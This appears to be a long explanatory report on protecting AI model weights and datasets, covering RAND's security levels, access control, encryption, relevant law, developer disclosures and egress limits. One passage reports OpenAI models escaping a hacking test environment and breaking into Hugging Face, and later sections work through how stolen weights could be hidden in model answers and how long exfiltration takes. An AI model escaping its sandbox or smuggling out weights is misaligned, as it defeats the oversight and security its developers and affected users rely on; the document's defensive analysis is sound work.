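# Technical and legal protection of AI model weights and datasets against unauthorised access

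## What is protected, from whom, and by what means

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. A developer starts with random values, runs a very large collection of text, images or other material (the training dataset) through the model, and adjusts the values step by step until the model's predictions are good. The resulting weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable software and hardware can run the model. Developers protect weights and datasets with technical measures, mainly access control, encryption and monitoring, and with legal rights such as trade secret law, copyright and contract. Some of these rights exist only if the owner has restricted access to the files by technical means.

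### The files

The size of a weight file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion weights. At the 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight that Moonshot's format uses, they take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB), which is also the estimate in Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. A copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, takes up 1.56 TB in 118 files, with most of the weight files at about 17 gigabytes each. The difference probably comes from scaling factors that the 4-bit format needs and from some parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would take up 5.6 TB.

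K3 is large for a file but still practical to steal. The whole model fits on a 2 TB portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 21 minutes (three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second). RAND (2024), a US research organisation, nonetheless counts size as an advantage for the defender in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because terabytes are easier to monitor or block than a small file. This advantage depends on somebody measuring how much data leaves the network.

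Datasets vary more in size. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a public dataset of filtered web text, holds 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes up 44 TB. Raw web data takes up even more space. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a single two-week crawl with 2.14 billion pages and 360 tebibytes of content. The plain text extracted from that crawl takes up 5.84 tebibytes when compressed, roughly the size of a big model.

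RAND concentrated on weights rather than data for two reasons. First, the weights are the product of the developer's data, algorithms and computation, which cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to estimates RAND cites. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Second, protecting training data is less feasible, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators and so never had exclusive control of it.

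The second argument looks weaker now than it did in 2024. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), an outside firm, DatologyAI, prepared all the pretraining data and generated over 8 trillion tokens of it synthetically. Rivals cannot simply collect such text from the public web, so its owner has something to keep secret. A third asset, know-how about training methods, is harder to protect than weights or data. According to a follow-up RAND report, a company can centralise weights on secured servers, but algorithmic insights leak through code, documents and conversation.

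### Where the copies sit

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts model weights with cryptocurrency keys, which owners can keep on devices that never touch the internet. Weights are useful almost only while they are online, because users have to reach the servers that run them and researchers have to load them to develop the next model. Protection would be fairly easy if a developer could keep one encrypted copy of the weights in a vault.

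RAND lists five environments where copies of the weights need protection: the training cluster, the research environment, internal deployment for the company's own staff, public deployment through an API (an interface that lets customers' programs send requests), and the premises of other organisations that run the model themselves. Exposure differs considerably between them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that during training the weights change continually and stay on a few tightly managed clusters. After release, the developer replicates a fixed version across rented chips in other companies' data centres, where it stays in memory for as long as the service runs.

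Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which customers rent models from many developers, has a separate deployment account for each developer in each geographical region. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into these accounts, and the developer has no access to them. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also means that the developer relies on Amazon's security to protect those copies.

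Unplanned copies are also a problem. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Contractors pose a similar problem for datasets, since a firm that prepares a dataset holds a copy of it, at least for a while.

The owner cannot recall a stolen copy, because it works independently of the original. Weights, for example, can run on a machine with no network connection. A bank can cancel a stolen card only because the card needs the bank's systems to accept it. Theft also leaves the owner's copy intact, so the owner may not notice it, and each new holder can make further copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early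 2024.

### Kinds of unauthorised access

In an outside intrusion, someone without authorised access gets into the system through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The intruder can also be an AI model. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face warned in an alert that internal datasets and user credentials had been exposed, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

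In insider copying, an employee who is authorised to open the weights for work copies them for a rival, a foreign government or a future start-up. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many methods of attack but reached a consensus that insiders are a significant risk. Measures against insiders also help against outsiders, because an intruder who has taken over an employee's account is hard to distinguish from the employee.

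Weights can leak through someone the owner willingly gave them to, such as a research partner or customer who receives them lawfully and then passes them on. LLaMA apparently spread this way after Meta gave it to approved researchers. Such a leak could happen even if every security control on Meta's own servers worked as designed.

Automated collection against the owner's wishes needs no break-in either. A program called a scraper copies pages in bulk from a website that is open to readers but whose owner forbids such copying. AI developers, who are the victims elsewhere in this report, often do this collecting. The counterpart for models is distillation, in which a program sends a model a huge number of questions and its operator trains another model on the answers. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities, although the first one's weights never leave the server. US security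 agencies warned that six China-based firms had run such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). K3 is also under suspicion because White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends reported the accusation.

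### Access control, logging and monitoring

An access control system first checks who is asking, by password, hardware key or both, and then looks up what that person or program may do. Under the usual rule, called least privilege, each account gets only the permissions its work requires. Permissions can also expire. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI uses an in-house system called AccessManager to grant researchers time-limited access, and that changes to the infrastructure need approval from several people. A rule that no one can access the weights without a second person's approval is called two-party authorisation.

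For weights, the most useful distinction is between reading a file and using it. A person who chats with a model uses its weights but has no read access to them, because a server program reads them and returns only text. Much of the work inside a company could run the same way. RAND argues that most uses do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put a copy-resistant interface between its staff and the file.

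A log records which account opened which file, when, and from where. Monitoring means that people or programs check the log for unusual activity, such as an account that normally reads a few megabytes a day suddenly reading two terabytes. A log alone doesn't prevent unauthorised access, but it helps people discover it sooner and may later serve as evidence in court.

These protections cover only the systems on which they are installed. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain* lists misconfigured systems and extra copies without proper oversight among the routes to weight theft, and both bypass good access control. For this reason, RAND calls gathering all copies into a small number of monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls.

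### Encryption in three states

Encryption turns a file into apparently random bits that only the holder of a key can turn back into the original. It is routine for both stored files and files in transit. The key to a stored file sits in a separate key management service, so someone who steals the disk cannot read the file. When files are sent, the two computers agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything between them using the standard protocol, TLS. AWS requires a recent version of TLS for all traffic to its services.

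The third state is use. Weights protected by ordinary encryption must be decrypted before the processor can use them, because a model produces its output by multiplying its inputs by its weights and adding up the results, billions of times over. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and the input is 6, so the product should be 3. Encryption might turn the 0.5 into a bit pattern that reads as 81,344. Multiplying that by 6 gives a number unrelated to 3, and decrypting the result does not correct it. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations directly on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for models of this size.

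A chip could in principle keep the weights encrypted in its memory and decrypt each one as it fetches it, but it fetches them very often. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), so a server handling a single request reads around 50 gigabytes of weights per token. Jain and colleagues conclude that encrypting the main memory of a GPU, the type of processor that runs most models, would slow these reads prohibitively. The weights therefore stay in memory in readable form for as long as the service runs.

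Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a running program even from the machine's operator, so fewer people can access the program's memory. Security specialists still consider the problem unsolved. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field most needs. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

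### What each law requires

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it improperly, for instance by theft or in breach of a duty of confidence.

Copyright protects only original works with a human author. Many texts in a dataset qualify, though the rights usually belong to whoever wrote them and not to the dataset's owner. Whether weights qualify is doubtful, because an automated process computes them. This doubt also affects whether weights are covered by anti-circumvention rules such as section 1201 of US copyright law, which apply when someone bypasses a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Bypassing the measure does not breach these rules if the file it protects is not such a work.

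Computer-misuse offences require access to a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, so they cover outside intruders better than insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person does not break the federal statute by opening files they are entitled to open, even for a bad purpose. Contracts can prohibit such misuse, but they bind only the parties. Licence terms can expressly cover weights as well as code, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026). Statutes can also impose security duties on developers. These duties apply once a company or model meets the statute's definition, which often depends on the amount of computation used in training.

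### One model file, from training to deployment

A hypothetical company trains a model with one trillion 16-bit weights. A contractor sends it the dataset over an encrypted connection and is obliged by contract to delete its own copy. If the contractor scraped the text, copyright and anti-circumvention law already bear on how it did so.

Once a day during training, the cluster saves a checkpoint, a 2 TB snapshot of the weights so far. Storage encryption and access control protect each checkpoint. After three months there are about ninety, and the later ones are nearly as good as the final model. These protections are also the company's evidence that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, so its trade secret claim starts at this stage. A statutory security duty may start here too, well before the company has any customers.

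A researcher now wants to test the finished version. A colleague approves the request, the permission lasts a day, and the log records the read. If she copies the file to a private drive, monitoring may catch the transfer. The company can sue her under her employment contract and trade secret law, but computer-misuse law may well not apply, since she was entitled to open the file.

Before release, engineers compress the weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks the file to half a terabyte. The most widely distributed version is therefore also the quickest to steal. The developer encrypts the file and sends it to a cloud company, which stores a copy in each of, say, ten regions. From then on, the developer depends on the cloud company's access control and on the contract between them.

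In each region, an inference server fetches the key, decrypts the file and loads it into GPU memory. Storage encryption no longer protects the decrypted weights, so their security depends on the isolation of the machine, perhaps confidential computing, and perhaps an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave in a given time. An intruder who copies the memory breaks computer-misuse law and, if the earlier protections were reasonable, trade secret law.

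Customers can reach the model only through accounts, which are subject to terms of service and request limits. A customer who distils the model breaches those terms if they forbid distillation. Computer-misuse law applies poorly to someone with a genuine account, and copyright in the weights, if there is any, is hardly relevant when nobody has copied them.

A year later the company replaces the model and deletes the ten regional copies. The ninety checkpoints are still in storage, and their permissions are a year out of date unless someone has kept them on the list of files to guard.

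## A security standard for weights: RAND's five levels

By early 2024, several AI developers had promised stronger security for more capable models, but each described that security in its own terms. Outsiders could hardly tell whether a company expected to stop an amateur hacker or a foreign intelligence service. In its 2024 report, RAND proposed a common scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. RAND offered the levels as guidance, not a compliance regime, but former officials, journalists and developers now use them to describe how well a company protects its weights.

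### Attack vectors and attackers

RAND based the levels on a list of 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes by which an attacker can reach a protected file, grouped into nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen or guessed credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a forgotten copy. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation or exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four extend beyond software: eavesdropping and other unusual ways into closed networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting a spy hired. Some of these attacks are cheap (a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device), and the most drastic is a military takeover.

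For each attack vector, RAND looked for evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system. Without such evidence, it kept the vector if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to undisclosed cases.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes describe operations more than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can belong to OC4 or OC5 depending on how much priority it gives to stealing the weights.

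### How RAND judged which attacker can do what

The 38 attack vectors and five attacker classes make 190 combinations. RAND asked its experts to rate the feasibility of these from 1 (low) to 5 (high), showed them the tentative results, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where they could debate each other. Some experts gave ranges or only comments, so the final scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND overruled experts when known attacks contradicted them, for example when someone called an attack infeasible for a class that had already carried it out.

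A score estimates how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. If the vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts had to assume that the company has it. The operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. In its press release, RAND (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, where an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of success and the most capable state more than 80%.

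The probability of theft can be lower or higher than any of these numbers, depending on how many steps the theft takes and how many attackers try. If a theft takes three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it succeeds about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If ten amateurs each have an independent 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since the same defence may stop all ten, but a popular target still needs more protection than one would infer from a single score.

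The scores are structured expert opinion, not measurements. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they saw tentative scores before commenting, which may have made their answers more alike. Fourteen of the 32 worked for the AI companies whose security was at issue. The experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but much less about states, physical access and side channels (clues such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions or response times). Evidence about states is also the thinnest, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that worry developers most. RAND warns that its scores may be too low because most state operations never become public.

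RAND's scores also describe conditions in 2024. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this representative of what AI-driven searches are uncovering across the industry. An attacker with a comparable model can search for the same flaws, so the scores for the lower classes probably underrate what an amateur can do today.

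RAND used the scores to assign each defence to a security level. A defence against a given vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. For example, if a vector scores 1 for the three weaker classes and 3 for OC4, the defence against it first appears in SL4. Eight vectors fit this pattern, feasible for states but not for criminals or amateurs. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because defences interact and some protect against many vectors at once.

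### The five levels

SL1 should stop amateurs, as well as experienced hackers who attack targets at random. Much of what it requires comes with a modern cloud service, including multifactor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity), least privilege, access logs and regular software updates. RAND advises companies at this level to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add flaws than to remove them.

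SL2 should stop most professional hackers who look for easy opportunities and put only moderate effort into any one target. At this level, the company keeps weights on servers, never on staff laptops, stores encryption keys in a separate management service, and tracks copies across its network. People who open sensitive systems need a hardware security key. Outsiders review the company's defences, and a bounty programme pays them for reporting flaws. Hardly any of these measures are specific to AI, and the main danger is that the company forgets to apply them somewhere. SL2 does not yet cover insiders.

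SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The defender has to assume that the attacker already has something valuable, such as an employee's account or a zero-day (a software flaw the vendor doesn't yet know about). SL3 therefore requires two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. It also calls for honeypots, which are decoy files or machines that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any access is suspicious.

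SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups. The top countries can run more than a hundred such operations a year. At this level RAND no longer trusts software alone at the critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave and protects the monitoring logs, and confidential computing protects the weights while they are in use. The company bans personal devices near the weights, vets investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It needs four independent layers of security, partly because states hold large stocks of zero-days.

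SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Except for the copies that serve users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, and nobody may enter unsupervised. Nobody can recover a lost key, because an attacker could exploit any recovery route. The model takes the same time over every answer, so an attacker can't learn anything from its response times. The number of independent layers doubles again, to eight. RAND claims only that such a system could "plausibly" thwart most of these operations, and in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

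### The main measures

Once all copies of the weights are in a few monitored systems, the next step is to reduce the number of people who can read them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some insisted that weights are not secure unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

A narrow interface makes this disagreement less serious. Suppose a researcher wants to see how a model behaves when she alters one of its layers. With access to the file, she might copy two terabytes to her own workspace. With a narrow interface, she sends the alteration to a service that holds the weights, and the service applies it and returns the model's answers with a few statistics. The service's code should be short and use as little outside software as possible, so that people can check all of it. The service also has to restrict what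 it returns, because otherwise someone could copy the whole file through repeated requests.

Some work will still need direct access, which should require two-party authorisation. The approver should understand the work, and the system must check that the two accounts belong to different people. A thief then has to take over two accounts instead of one, and a bribed employee needs an accomplice or a careless approver.

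Careless approvers are a problem. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes a similar situation, in which employees review commands proposed by its coding model. Reviewers appear likely to miss harmful commands with even simple disguises, probably because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely. A colleague who approves twenty legitimate requests for weight access each week may well approve a malicious one just as readily. Administrators are another weak point, since someone who can change the approval rule may be able to get access without anyone's approval.

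Under SL3's insider-threat programme, staff know that the company monitors their use of the weights, and they have a channel for reporting worrying behaviour. RAND also asks for an elite, well-funded external red team, a group that attacks the company with its permission to test whether its defences work in practice. The team has access to designs and code, and must also play a malicious employee. At SL4, the testers try to get the weights out, both by hand and with automated tools.

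In 2024 RAND found that developers had not widely implemented any of its priority measures, which included storing weights centrally, authorising fewer people to access them, hardening interfaces, running insider-threat programmes and using outside red teams. It judged all of the measures feasible within a year.

### The August 2026 specification of SL3

The 2024 benchmarks were starting points, and many of their entries were as broad as "insider threat program". RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) replaces these with 262 security controls, which are requirements specific enough for an assessor to check. It adapts them from Special Publication 800-53 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a catalogue of more than a thousand controls and refinements from which US federal agencies choose their protections. One entry in the catalogue is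 dual authorisation, NIST's name for two-party authorisation.

Large cloud companies already document their compliance with this catalogue for government customers, and an AI developer that rents computers from one of them can reuse part of that evidence. Auditors also know how to assess compliance by examining records, interviewing staff and testing the security mechanisms.

The 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and they should protect weights from organised crime and insiders. The 2024 scores suggest a similar number, 30, because only states can use eight of the 38 vectors. RAND may have used a slightly different cutoff this time.

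RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. That pace, about 44 controls a month on the fast schedule or 22 on the slow one, sounds ambitious, although any serious company will already have many of the general ones. The timeline is a design goal, not a record of what a company has achieved. In 2024, RAND similarly estimated that the priority measures would take a year, but two and a half years later the leading developers reportedly still fell short of SL3 or had barely reached it. That gives some reason to doubt the new estimate, though the delay may reflect the developers' priorities more than the difficulty of the work.

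RAND has also matched individual controls to published lists of threats. For example, it links role-based limits on weight access to model theft and supply-chain attacks. An auditor must also ask what would prove that a control works. Three attack vectors from the 2024 list illustrate this.

An engineer might copy a checkpoint to a spare storage account to investigate a crash and never delete it. Central storage and monitoring of copies guard against this, but a written policy is weak evidence that a company does either. An auditor would want the list of approved locations and the results of an automated search everywhere else for files of similar size and format. She could also place a dummy two-terabyte file where no weights should be and time how long the company takes to notice.

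Two-party authorisation should stop a bribed employee from reading the weights alone. To test this, the auditor would check that every read of the weights over, say, the past three months was approved by a different person, and she would try to approve a request of her own. She would also ask which accounts can read the weights without approval, and this list is probably the most revealing evidence. It will include some automated accounts, because inference servers have to load weights at any hour, and a thief who controls one of those accounts can read the weights without a second person's approval.

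The measure against a flaw in the machine-learning software is a narrow interface with as little code as possible. The evidence would be a complete inventory of the programs that access the weights, including outside libraries and their versions, along with the red team's original findings and the results of a second test after the repairs. A report that finds no flaws is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how long the testers had and what they could see, because two days of testing from outside the network could find nothing in almost any system.

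### What developers say they have in place

No developer has published evidence of this quality. Public documents contain plenty of promises and self-descriptions, and very little that an outsider has checked.

Anthropic has published the most. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are Anthropic's own scale, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders, so a researcher with approved access to the weights, who is the obvious person to bribe, is within the scope of SL3 but outside that of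 ASL-3. Anthropic also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

The same report lists ten notable controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, egress limits, hardware keys, and a rule that only approved software may run on employees' devices. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the company's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid. These measures correspond well to RAND's vectors, but the list is a self-report, and the public version redacts a footnote to the two-party rule. The August edition lists the same ten controls and withholds caveats on six of them without identifying which six, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger.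 There are good reasons to hide exceptions from attackers, but readers cannot tell how large the exceptions are.

Anthropic's promises have become looser over the same period. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework behind the ASLs, tied each level to specific lists of controls, which the company later found too rigid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead sets public but non-binding goals, and the company grades itself on them. It cites RAND's assessment of SL5 as an example of protection that one company may be unable to achieve alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the roadmap of goals and the regular risk reports. Anthropic is being candid about what it can manage, but outsiders learn less when it keeps a looser promise.

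Some promises have led to reported action. Anthropic said in 2024 that it would build an in-house security team and confirmed the following spring that it had, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic did not say how many accounts still have access, the number RAND's experts argued about.

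In November Anthropic went further and postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve weight security. Mathur reports that it has also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. I would normally trust a delay more than a list of controls, because the company gives something up by delaying, but this too is the company's own account.

OpenAI has disclosed less. In 2024 it described time-limited permissions and multi-person approvals. It also says that model security is a main priority and that it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Limited disclosure is weak evidence about the quality of its security, since a company with excellent security might also prefer not to describe it.

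The closest thing to an outside assessment is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The press accounts do not identify the missing controls. Still, the assessment is consistent with Anthropic's own documents, which leave sophisticated insiders out of scope and so do not claim to meet SL3.

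Outside testers can find vulnerabilities that a company has missed. According to ai.rud.is, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI traffic and found several new vulnerabilities. That test covered the monitoring of AI agents, not the storage of weights. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require more of developers. California, New York and the EU already require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce their security standards.

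### Can a company stop a determined state?

Sceptics object that all this effort is wasted on the most dangerous attackers, and they have a good deal of evidence. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and a statement by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state can use the same zero-day against many targets, so each further attack takes few extra resources. In 2024 RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. Anthropic conceded in its August report that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. RAND also assumed that the attacking state is foreign, and a company whose own government wants the weights is in a much worse position.

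Some experts thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) weakens the case for the most pessimistic view by concluding that companies could now build SL5 facilities for running finished models with proven technology. The design splits the facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically restrict data to flowing in one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would prove mathematically that the design behaves as specified. Because these centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit a commercial chatbot or a research team that changes its code every day. RAND still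 recommends detailed design and prototyping, so the proposal has not yet been tested against a real attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) offers a first version of a standard for data centres where developers also have to work productively.

More importantly, the objection treats security as all or nothing. A country that can run more than a hundred standard operations a year can run only a handful at top priority. If a developer reaches SL4, the country has to use one of those few on the weights and give up something else. Delaying a theft is also very useful. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the usual gap between US and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months, so a theft that takes a year longer may yield little that the thief could not have built by then. The argument about delay is weaker when the worry is that a group that could never have trained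 the model itself will gain a dangerous capability.

The sceptics therefore seem right that today's commercial services cannot count on keeping out a state that makes their weights a top priority. SL3 is still useful, because criminals and insiders far outnumber top-priority state operations. It is harder to decide how much speed a company should give up for SL4. According to The Free Press Journal, Rosen thinks better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see, all of which could slow development.

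### Know-how outside the weight files

Another objection is that a rival may not need the weights if it can learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on training know-how, reports that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, per year, so a rival who obtains a year's worth of such improvements could train an equally good model with about a third of the computation.

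An idea of this kind may fit into a few sentences, so an alarm for terabytes leaving the network will not detect it. The researchers identify 44 attack vectors for insights. The experts they consulted rated attacks that use human intelligence or exploit weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Often an employee reveals too much at a conference or over dinner, so nobody has to break in.

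Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalisation, which applies least privilege to knowledge, so that each person learns only the part of a project that their work requires. The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are progressively stricter. The two lowest consist largely of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and an insider-threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company may need shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on its researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these restrictions to hurt productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because ideas are part of everybody's daily work.

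The objection is correct, but it does not make weight security less useful. A thief who has only the methods still has to pay for data and training, which a thief of the weights avoids. Weights also reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a company that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights as well. It can still choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

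Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This should make it harder to take code and documents, but it will do less to stop researchers from taking what they remember to another company.

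## Limiting and checking what leaves an inference server

An inference server has to send answers to customers, so its owner cannot disconnect it. But the owner can limit how much it sends, because weights are very large and answers are small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day (cited in Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*). At 48 bits per word (six characters, counting the space, at eight bits each), this averages 56 megabits per second, which many household connections can carry. A model with one trillion 16-bit weights takes up as much space as 3.3 days of that text.

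### How long a copy takes under an egress limit

A thief who has to stay under an egress limit needs at least this long:

time to copy = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion parameters at 16 bits each contains 16 trillion bits, which would take about 18.5 days to copy at 10 megabits per second. A thief who first compressed the file sixteenfold would need about 1.2 days. The number of bits per parameter therefore matters as much as the limit on transfer speed. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but at 4 bits each, copying them would take about 13 days, less time than for the smaller model at 16 bits.

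The limit on outgoing data has to cover all servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had a separate limit of 10 megabits per second, the attacker could send out a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes.

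Anthropic introduced egress limits, among other protections, with Claude Opus 4, and says its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. In its fuller report, Anthropic calls the limits experimental, while many of the other new controls follow established practice. It wants to lower the limits until even an attacker who has thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. It also sees the limits as preparation for keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary. Setting the limits forced staff to find out what data was leaving the company's systems, which has already helped them detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic gives no rate in either document, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the limits would delay a theft.

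The lowest workable limit depends on how much legitimate traffic the server must send. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the data a company's best model sends out over its lifetime would probably exceed the model's own size by no more than a few orders of magnitude. If customers wanted far more text than that, he argued, the company would do better to spend more on training a better model. A year of OpenAI's 2024 traffic comes to about 110 times the size of the trillion-parameter model, which is consistent with his estimate.

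Greenblatt also proposed compressing the answers. The protected data centre holds the strong model and a weaker one whose theft would do little harm, and a second copy of the weaker model runs outside. Both copies make the same next-token predictions, so the data centre only has to send the information needed to correct them. He thought this might reduce answers to about 0.1 bits per token, a hundredfold saving, but was very unsure. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, guessed that there was a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft by anyone who doesn't get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a later paper on compressing text with language models, claims large gains in its subtitle.

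### The compression study

Thieves can also use compression, and Brown and colleagues studied how much it helps them. The researchers assume that the thief already controls an inference server and can read the weights, but cannot physically remove a drive. Because the provider inspects all outgoing traffic, the thief uses steganography, hiding the data in the model's ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the thief controls.

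The time to copy is then the size of the compressed weights divided by the hidden data that leaves each day. For the size, Brown and colleagues take 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. This choice looks dated because the work goes back to a shorter version, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* They allow up to 200,000 accounts (0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users) and let up to a tenth of each answer carry hidden data. With these upper values, their formula gives the following times:

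| What each user receives per day | Without compression | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

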